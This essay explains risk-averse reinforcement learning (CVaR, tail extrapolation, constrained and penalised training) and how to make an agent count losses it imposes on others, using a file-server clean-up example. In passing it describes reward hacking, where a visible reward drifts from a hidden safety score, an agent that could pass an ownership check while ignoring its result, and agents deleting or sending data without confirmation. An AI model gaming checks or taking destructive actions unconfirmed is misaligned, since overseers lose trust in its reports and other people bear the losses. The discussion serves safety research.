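CVaR is an average of VaRs, and an agent can learn VaR step by step from all its episodes. Luo and Delage therefore add the average VaR over the worst share of outcomes to the basic CVaR update as a second training signal. They tested this in a maze, a moon landing and a pole-balancing task, with ten training runs for each. In the maze, the basic method failed, return capping found the safe path in only some runs, and the new method settled on it quickly. In the moon landing, only the new method's agent learned to land on the safe side almost every time. It is still unknown whether the VaR part of the method always reaches the best policy, but its weight can be reduced to zero during training so that only the basic CVaR update is used by the end.

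It's hard to say which of these methods is best, because each paper finds that its own method wins on tasks that the researchers modified to bring out the difference between cautious and ordinary behaviour. The mixed policy, for example, did well in the tests by Luo and colleagues but learned the ordinary policy in the moon landing test by Mead and colleagues. All three papers agree that the basic method often fails and that an agent has to learn from good episodes as well as bad ones.

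### Losses beyond the data

A batch of 400 episodes contains about four of the worst outcomes when α is 1%, but usually none when α is 0.01%. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, estimate CVaR at such small values of α by extrapolating from large losses to larger ones. They model the tail of the loss distribution with extreme value theory, which others have used to forecast rare failures from short tests.

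They choose a high threshold u and measure how far each loss above it exceeds it. They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has two parameters: σ for their scale and ξ for how heavy the tail is. If s is the share of losses above u divided by the much smaller share of interest, the average loss in that smaller share is approximately

u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

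For example, suppose 5% of episodes lose more than 100 points and the fit gives σ = 40 and ξ = 0.25. For the average loss in the worst 0.1% of episodes, s is 50 and the formula gives about 507 points. If ξ were close to zero, the estimate would be about 296. An estimate of ξ from a small sample can easily be off by that much, so these loss estimates are useful but far from certain.

The threshold u is also hard to choose, because a low one includes ordinary losses that don't follow the curve, while a high one leaves too few losses to fit. An automatic test chooses u in each round. The method did better than direct averaging in simulations, and Davar and colleagues also applied it to hedging a financial option. But each round requires a separate batch of episodes for every parameter of the policy, which rules out this form of the method for a language model with billions of parameters.

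### CVaR in language models

For a language model, an episode is one reply, which a reward model scores. Risk-averse RLHF, a method from 2024, trains on the worst α share of a model's possible replies to each prompt.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how training on the worst replies affects more typical ones. Their main experiments used a very small model with 70 million parameters. The table compares versions trained with the older method on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of replies. Higher scores are better throughout, and the last column is close to an ordinary average.

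| Task | Trained on | Average score, worst 20% | Average score, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding harmful replies | worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harmful replies | worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Avoiding toxic text | worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |

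Training on the worst replies improved them in all three tasks. The near-average score fell only for film reviews, from 0.89 to 0.79, and the evidence for that drop is weak because scores in that task varied by about 0.25 between training runs. The score did not fall on the two safety tasks, perhaps because the worst replies there were bad enough to lower the average too.

The researchers also trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining. On film reviews it scored 0.67 at the 20% level and 0.90 at the 80% level, about as well as the better of the two versions at each level. Telling an untrained model how cautious to be worked poorly.

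The worst 10% or 20% of replies are still common. For rarer ones, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces it. As training makes bad replies rarer, the model gets fewer chances to unlearn them. Penalising bad replies more heavily usually lowers the average reward.

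One method trains a second model to produce low-scoring replies that the first model might give, then makes those replies less probable in the first model. In a toy test with one prompt and two-token replies, this made swear words much rarer than ordinary training did, at almost the same average reward. With models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, the method gave a better balance between average performance and the frequency of very bad replies, even though the first model received half as many updates because the second model used the rest of the computing budget.

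That balance depended on the main model being almost fully trained. In settings where it was far from fully trained, ordinary training with twice as many updates did much better. The second model may also have trouble finding bad replies from a model that almost never gives them, which is where a developer would most want help. Because the second model is trained to misbehave, a leak could also do harm.

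### When the loss falls on someone else

In all these experiments, unlike in the shared server example, the disaster lowers the agent's own return. In the maze, the toll is subtracted from that return. In the driving task, the rewards that Greenberg and colleagues took from earlier work didn't explicitly include collisions, so they added a penalty of 5 points for every moment the two cars overlapped. A real crash would also hurt the driver in front, and the agent learned to protect that driver because the designers had included crashes in its score.

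Suppose the guard in the maze penalized someone other than the agent. The short path would then return about 10 points on average, compared with 2 for the long one, and would never produce a terrible episode for the agent. An agent trained on CVaR would take the short path every time, and the other person would lose an average of 6.4 points per episode, and occasionally more than 100.

The same thing happens on the server. At α = 10%, the careful method's worst 10% of tasks are all ordinary failures, so its CVaR on the recorded score is 0. The fast method fails on only about 5% of tasks, so half of its worst 10% are successes and its CVaR is about 0.50. Counting the outside loss reverses the ranking. The fast method causes a deletion in 0.01% of tasks, which is 0.1% of its worst tenth. Each deletion subtracts 2,000 points, so the method's CVaR falls by 2, to about −1.50.

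| Objective | Careful method | Fast method, recorded score | Fast method, full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| CVaR at 1% | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| CVaR at 0.01% | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |

On the recorded score, moving from the average to CVaR at 10% increases the fast method's lead from 0.05 to 0.50. A small enough α removes the lead, because the worst tasks of both methods are then all zeros, but no choice of α puts the careful method ahead, and neither does exponential utility. The agent receives only the recorded score, which is always 0 or 1, and by that score the fast method is safer because it gets fewer zeros. Any measure that doesn't rate a method higher for failing more often will therefore rank the fast method at least as high as the careful one.

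Training on worst outcomes can help when the score registers a disaster but understates it. If reward clipping turns the −2,000 for a deletion into −1, the fast method still has the higher average score. But at α = 5%, its CVaR is −0.002, slightly below the careful method's 0, because a deletion scores lower than any ordinary failure. This difference favors the careful method, though it is so small that training might never detect it. If a deletion scores 0 like any other failure, CVaR can't distinguish between them.

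When the score includes the whole loss, the careful method already has the higher average, and CVaR at α = 10% adds no information in this example. Both methods score a full 1 on at least 90% of tasks, so each method's CVaR is 1 − (1 − average)/0.10. This ranks the two methods as the average does, with a gap ten times as wide.

A smaller α can change which method the agent chooses. If the fast method deleted data only once in 100,000 tasks, it would have the better full average and the better CVaR at 10% (0.30 against 0). At 1%, however, its CVaR would be −2, and an agent trained at that level would choose the careful method. The careful method has the better CVaR when α is below about 7%. Someone who thinks a few more successful clean-ups can't justify wiping out another team's data would want α below that point, while someone content with the average would see the lost clean-ups as waste.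 The choice of α can reflect either preference, but the mathematics can't determine whose preference should decide it. An agent could also face a separate limit on the harm it does.

Training at such a low α would be difficult even if the score included the loss. If the agent used the fast method in batches of 400 clean-ups, with deletions back at one in 10,000, about 24 batches in 25 would contain no deletion. With α at 1%, the agent would train on the worst four tasks in each batch. In the batches without a deletion, all four would score 0, and the basic method would learn nothing from them, just as in the maze. In the remaining batch, a single deletion would enter the update with a weight of −2,000, which could destabilise training.

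Return capping would avoid the empty batches because the agent would also learn from ordinary successes and failures, but it still couldn't learn about a deletion that hasn't happened. Extrapolation wouldn't help either, because fitting a curve requires losses of increasing size, and the only bad outcomes on the server are ordinary failures, scored 0, and deletions, scored about −2,000. Creating more of the dangerous cases is more promising. If every deletion involved a folder whose owner had left the company, as in the earlier testing example, a batch of only such tasks would contain about four deletions. As with testing, the operator would have to know which folders are dangerous and use a copy of the server.

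## How can losses that fall on others be made to count?

There are five main ways to make losses that fall on others count. A developer can subtract the losses from the agent's score, set a separate limit on them, or measure the risk of a whole system and penalize each part for its share. Developers can also inspect both how an agent works and what it achieves, and operators can reduce how much it can destroy.

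### Putting a price on the loss

On the shared server, the fast method's recorded score is about 0.05 points per task higher than the careful method's, but the fast method deletes another team's data once in 10,000 tasks. If the operator subtracts more than about 499 points for each deletion, the careful method scores higher and training favours it. The other team loses 2,000 points per deletion, so the operator could underestimate the loss by nearly three-quarters and training would still favour the careful method.

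Setting the penalty too high is also a mistake. A version of the fast method that deleted data only once in 100,000 tasks would be better than the careful method, with a full average of 0.930 against 0.90, but a penalty above about 4,999 points would rule it out. Any penalty between 499 and 4,999 points leads to the right choice between methods, whether the fast method is the original or the safer version. An operator who is unsure should choose a higher penalty, because ruling out the safer version loses 0.03 points per task, while letting in the original loses 0.15 points per task, and the other team bears that loss.

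*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows what happens without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. It trained language models on small grid-based tasks with a visible reward and a hidden one, which measured safety and was not used in training. Training opened a gap between the two rewards that had not been there before. Bista warns that a penalty can fail too, since an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if the penalty is badly scaled or it expects to earn more elsewhere.

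Training can erase the size of a penalty, even when the penalty is set correctly. Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several attempts at the same task and compares their scores. The usual version subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one clean-up in a group of eight deletes another team's data and the other seven succeed. After this step, the deletion scores −2.65 whether the operator set the penalty at 500 points or 2,000, the same score an ordinary failure among seven successes would get.

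Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found this problem in a model that answers questions about images. Training raised the weight on harmful answers to more than four times its starting value, but the model still gave harmful answers to 10.2% of the test prompts, compared with 8.9% when the weight stayed fixed. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, standardise the task reward and the harm score separately before combining them, so the weight on harm keeps its effect. However, standardising within each group still removes the size of each harm. Leaving the scores unscaled, which Han also tested, preserves both the weight's effect and the size of each harm, but a score of −2,000 could then make training unstable.

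A penalty for a harmful deletion also has no effect until one happens, and the agent may never cause one during training. The operator can instead penalise the risky behaviour, for example by subtracting 0.2 points from every clean-up in which the agent deletes folders without tracing their owners. On average, this equals a 2,000-point penalty once in 10,000 tasks, but the agent incurs it every time and so has many chances to learn from it. Any penalty above 0.05 points would be enough. However, somebody has to know in advance which behaviour is risky and check the agent's logs for it.

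Legal liability can give an operator a reason to penalize its agent for somebody else's loss, because an operator who has to compensate the other team will want an agent that avoids deletions. Insurance turns that rare payment into a regular premium. An insurer that could tell the two methods apart would need to charge about 0.2 points per task for the fast one, four times what the operator gains by using it. If the premium is the same for both methods, the operator has no reason to give up the fast one.

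### Setting a separate limit

Instead of putting a price on harm, a developer can limit it. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which takes the standard picture of reinforcement learning (situations, actions and rewards) and adds a cost and a limit d on that cost. With S for the recorded score and L for the outside loss, the aim is to

maximise E[S] subject to E[L] ≤ d

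The developer no longer has to decide how many successful clean-ups would make up for a lost folder, only how much loss to accept.

In practice, training often turns the limit back into a penalty. It maximises E[S] − λ(E[L] − d), where λ is the penalty per point of loss. The training software raises λ while the average loss is above the limit and lowers it when the loss is below. In the server example, the fast method is no longer worth using once λ passes about 0.25, which is equivalent to a penalty of 499 points for a loss of 2,000. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, uses an adjustable penalty of this kind because results with a fixed penalty depend heavily on a hand-chosen weight.

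A limit on the average outside loss can still permit a rare disaster. The fast method's outside loss averages 0.2 points per task, so a limit of 0.2 permits it. Even a limit of 0.1 would let the agent use the fast method on half of its tasks. A developer could instead limit the probability of harm, or the CVaR of the outside loss, which is the average loss over the worst share of tasks. The table compares the fast method with one that causes small losses much more often.

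| | Fast method | Frequent small losses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside loss | 2,000 points in 1 task in 10,000 | 20 points in 1 task in 100 |
| Average cost | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of harm | 0.01% | 1% |
| CVaR of cost at 10% | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR of cost at 0.01% | 2,000 | 20 |

A limit on the probability of harm restricts frequent losses more than rare disasters, because it ignores the size of the loss. A limit on CVaR at 0.01% restricts the rare disaster more. CVaR at 10% can't distinguish the two methods, because all their losses fall within the worst tenth of tasks, which makes it ten times the average loss. A low enough limit on it can still help. For example, a limit of 0.2 would stop the agent from always using the fast method, but would permit the version that deletes data once in 100,000 tasks.

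*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends CVaR limits for medical treatment, where a low average number of complications can hide a few patients who suffer very badly. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) found the same problem in simulated robots with a limit of 25 on the cost of each episode. On one task, a robot's average cost was 20, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 204.

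Stricter limits didn't always help. In a navigation task with many hazards, tightening the limit made the robots nearly useless, while the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130. In running and walking tasks, several methods kept even the worst episodes within the limit and still performed well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest this is possible when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. But costs were controllable only in the running and walking tasks, so something else about those tasks could explain the difference. On the server, the careful method succeeds 90% of the time and harms nobody, so a strict limit should be practical.

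### Limits for language models

The best recent results for language models concern harmful answers, which are much more common than deletions on the server. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to give helpful answers while limiting their harmfulness, as rated by a second model. They compared the whole distribution of harmfulness ratings with the original model's, rather than limiting only the average. They could give more weight to the worst answers, and one version used the same weights as CVaR.

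| Version | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55% |
| Limit on average cost | 93% |
| Limit weighted like VaR | 88% |
| Limit weighted like CVaR | 97% |

The CVaR version's worst answers were better than those of the version with a limit on the average, but it was less helpful and its average cost was higher. The researchers produced these figures with the same rating model they used in training, so the improvement in the worst answers may be partly an artefact. On a separate set of harmful requests, the two versions were nearly even. Another model judged the CVaR version's answer less harmful 28.6% of the time and more harmful 24.9% of the time.

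A limit works only if the quantity it limits is measured correctly. Han trained a model with limits of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of harmless requests, and used a second model to estimate both rates. The second model overestimated refusals by 16 percentage points, so training pushed the first model to refuse less, even though it was wrongly refusing only about 2% of the time. Harmful answers fell only from 8.9% to 7.6%. After Han corrected the estimates with a few hundred labelled answers, harmful answers fell to 4.8%.

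Han also shows that when such a limit takes effect, the true rate of harm differs from the limit by the error in the estimate, and exceeds it when harm is underestimated. If the server's monitoring missed half of all deletions, a limit of 0.1 points per task would allow 0.2.

Another approach is to release a model only if it has been shown to meet its limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues set some data aside for a final safety test. They use the average and spread of the test results to calculate an upper bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

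This is a sensible rule for common harms, but the fast method would usually pass. Most sets of 1,000 test clean-ups contain no deletion, in which case the average and spread of the losses are both zero, and so is the upper bound. The paper also offers a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, whose bound would not fall to zero, but it would need about 2.4 billion clean-ups without a deletion to show, with 95% confidence, that the average loss was below 0.05 points.

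*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the usual estimates of both CVaR and the probability of harm become unreliable when violations are rare. Its alternative uses the average and variance of the cost, which on the server are both zero until the first deletion. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the agent more often on the most extreme cases it has met and reports fewer violations than methods that limit the average, but this training can't include cases the agent has never met.

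### Charging each part of a system its share

A price or limit on one agent can miss the extra harm when several components fail together. Bank regulators have a similar problem, because a bank's failure does the most damage when other banks are too weak to take over its business. Since the 2008 financial crisis, economists have developed several measures of how much each bank adds to the risk of the whole system.

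Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR, the value-at-risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in trouble. They measure the bank's contribution to systemic risk as the difference between that figure and the system's value-at-risk when the bank is in its normal state. Viral Acharya and colleagues proposed marginal expected shortfall (MES), a bank's average loss on the days when the whole system does worst.

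Suppose a clean-up agent, an archiving program and a backup program each cause other teams to lose 100 points on 1% of days. The agent and the archiving program use the same ownership records and always fail on the same days. The backup program fails independently.

| Component | Average loss per day | CoVaR contribution at 5% | MES at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up agent | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Archiving program | 1 | 200 | 100 |
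| Backup program | 1 | 100 | 1 |

The three components look equally risky on their own, but the first two account for nearly all of the loss on the worst days. The MES figures add up to 201, which is the system's average loss on its worst 1% of days, so an organisation could use them to divide a charge among the components. The CoVaR contributions don't add up this way. Charging by MES would give whoever runs the archiving program a reason to stop relying on the same records as the agent.

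There is some evidence that these measures are useful for banks. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a bank's own value-at-risk is a poor guide to how much it adds to the system's risk. Acharya and colleagues found that financial firms with a higher MES before the crisis tended to lose more during it. Neither measure shows that one bank caused another's losses, because the same shock might have hit both banks.

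AI agents are harder to measure this way because they may never have failed together, whereas banks' share prices provide a long daily record of joint gains and losses. Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. Liu and Li describe methods that change one step of a recorded run, repeat everything after it and compare the results. This shows which step mattered, but it requires restoring the earlier conditions exactly, which may be impossible after an irreversible action.

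Suppose an experiment finds that a deletion happened because the agent chose the wrong folder and a checker failed to block it. Correcting either mistake would have saved all 2,000 points. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory that some of these methods use, would assign 1,000 points of the loss to each component. That is still more than the 499 needed to make the agent prefer the careful method. If half the loss were too small to change a component's behaviour, the operator could charge each component the full 2,000, since either could have prevented the whole loss.

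Someone also needs the authority to collect the charge. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can charge every component it runs. Several organisations could agree to share records and divide their losses, but in an open environment nobody can make anyone take part.

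### Reporting severe failures separately

However a developer handles losses in training, somebody still has to decide whether the finished agent is safe enough to use. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a hard limit at this stage, so that a higher success rate can't make up for more severe failures. They suggest an organisation could require a minimum level of safety before moving an agent from an isolated trial to real work, and set stricter requirements for agents that act without human review.

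A score that combines task completion with resistance to attacks can hide weak resistance. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports training an agent to operate a computer. The agent completed 54.17% of the tasks on one benchmark and avoided 64.30% of the attacks on another. Its combined score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 58.80%. An agent that completed 80% of the tasks but avoided only about 46% of the attacks would get nearly the same score.

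For the server, a useful report would give the success rate, the number of tests, the number of deletions and the highest deletion rate consistent with the tests. After 1,000 tests, the fast method's report would probably show a 95% success rate, no deletions and a deletion rate that could be as high as 1 in 333. The last figure matters because the method would usually pass a rule of "no deletions in testing".

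A strict limit can be impossible to confirm by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion flight hours without such an error. Safety engineers therefore study the design as well. US nuclear regulators, for example, model thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

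### Inspecting the method

Foster and Young, who proved that pay based only on past returns can't screen out unskilled fund managers, similarly advise skilled managers to be more open about their strategies and to give investors precise, verifiable information about the risks.

Their impossibility result doesn't limit AI developers in the same way, because developers have more than a record of past scores. They can read the agent's action logs, recreate rare conditions on a copy of the server, and retrain an agent that uses a dangerous method. Few investors can do any of this with a fund manager. A developer who read ten logs of the fast method would see that the agent never checks who owns a folder, a danger that thousands of tests could miss.

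Software can do some of this checking. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool is labeled by its effects. The labels distinguish tools that only calculate or read, tools whose changes a user can correct later, and destructive tools, whose effects nobody can undo. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it.

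A program then replays the agent's actions and checks three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive action, read data before changing it, and avoid repeating an action that would have a second effect, such as creating the same event twice. In one set of tests, the original model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times. Most such actions might do no harm in real use, so the check can find dangerous behavior long before it causes a disaster.

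An agent might learn to pass the inspection without becoming any safer. Fund managers can disguise a dangerous strategy too, as Lo's shares-only fund showed. If training rewards the agent for looking up a folder's owner, it could look up every owner and ignore the answer. A developer can test for this by changing only the ownership record. If the agent deletes the folder whichever team the record names, the lookup isn't affecting its decision. Keeping some of these tests out of training also helps, because the agent can't learn to pass them specifically.

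A customer who buys a finished agent is in a weaker position, closer to an investor's. The customer may see only success rates, and the developer may want to keep its training methods secret for the same reason a fund hides its strategy. A reasonable compromise would probably be for the developer to share logs from tests the customer chooses.

### Reducing what an agent can destroy

The last approach is to make mistakes less harmful. If the operator's permissions let the agent delete only its own team's folders, it can't delete another team's data by mistake. Some clean-ups will then free too little space, but the restriction is worthwhile as long as the agent still succeeds on more than 90% of its tasks, which is the careful method's success rate. The restriction also works without an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes.

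Backups and reversible deletion let the agent keep wider access, provided the other team notices the loss in time. A related safeguard gives each request a unique key, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeated command. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study in which agents often repeated an action when they weren't sure the first attempt had worked. Adding unique keys reduced the rate from 28% to 4%.

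In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a filter that blocks an action unless it can find a series of steps to reverse it. A person first writes down how to reverse the effects of each tool. The filter then rates each possible series from 0 to 1 according to its weakest step, so one irreversible step gives the whole series a rating of 0. It blocks the action if no series reaches 0.80.

They tested the filter with six models on three kinds of customer service, and the average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541. On retail tasks, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the filter prevented. The filter clearly blocks some useful work, but it may still be worth using where a mistake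 would cause a large loss.

Asking a person to confirm each deletion also takes time. Suppose the time for each approval request on the server is equivalent to losing 0.01 points. The fast method then has a better full average than the careful one only if the person catches more than about 80% of the wrong deletions. That seems optimistic when 9,999 requests in 10,000 are harmless, because most people would soon approve them without looking. If all the wrong deletions occur in the 1% of tasks with a folder whose owner has left, as in the earlier testing example, the agent could ask only about those. The person would then see one hundredth as many requests, and about 1 in 100 would be for a wrong deletion.

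This works only if the agent recognises when to ask. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on examples of good behaviour in their simulated office. One model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never used. Asking for confirmation transferred less well, apparently because the model had linked it to the names of particular tools. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. Also training the model to avoid examples of bad behaviour brought no further improvement.

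Sometimes an agent does better to deal with a risk and continue than to ask or refuse. *Beyond Task Completion* trained its agent on examples of both refusing and dealing with a danger before continuing. The refusals accounted for most of the improvement in avoiding attacks, but adding the other examples let the agent complete more of its work while avoiding about as many attacks.

Safeguards can also encourage carelessness. The checker that blocks 99% of wrong deletions did so with the even faster method, which chooses the wrong folder once in 100 tasks. The operator can prevent this by also deducting points for near misses, the wrong choices that the checker blocks. Each wrong choice has a 1% chance of getting past the checker and causing a 2,000-point loss, so the operator should deduct about 20 points for it even when it is blocked. The even faster method's average score then falls from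 0.960 to about 0.76, while the fast method's barely changes, at about 0.948. Near misses are also 99 times as common as the deletions that get through, so the agent has far more examples to learn from.
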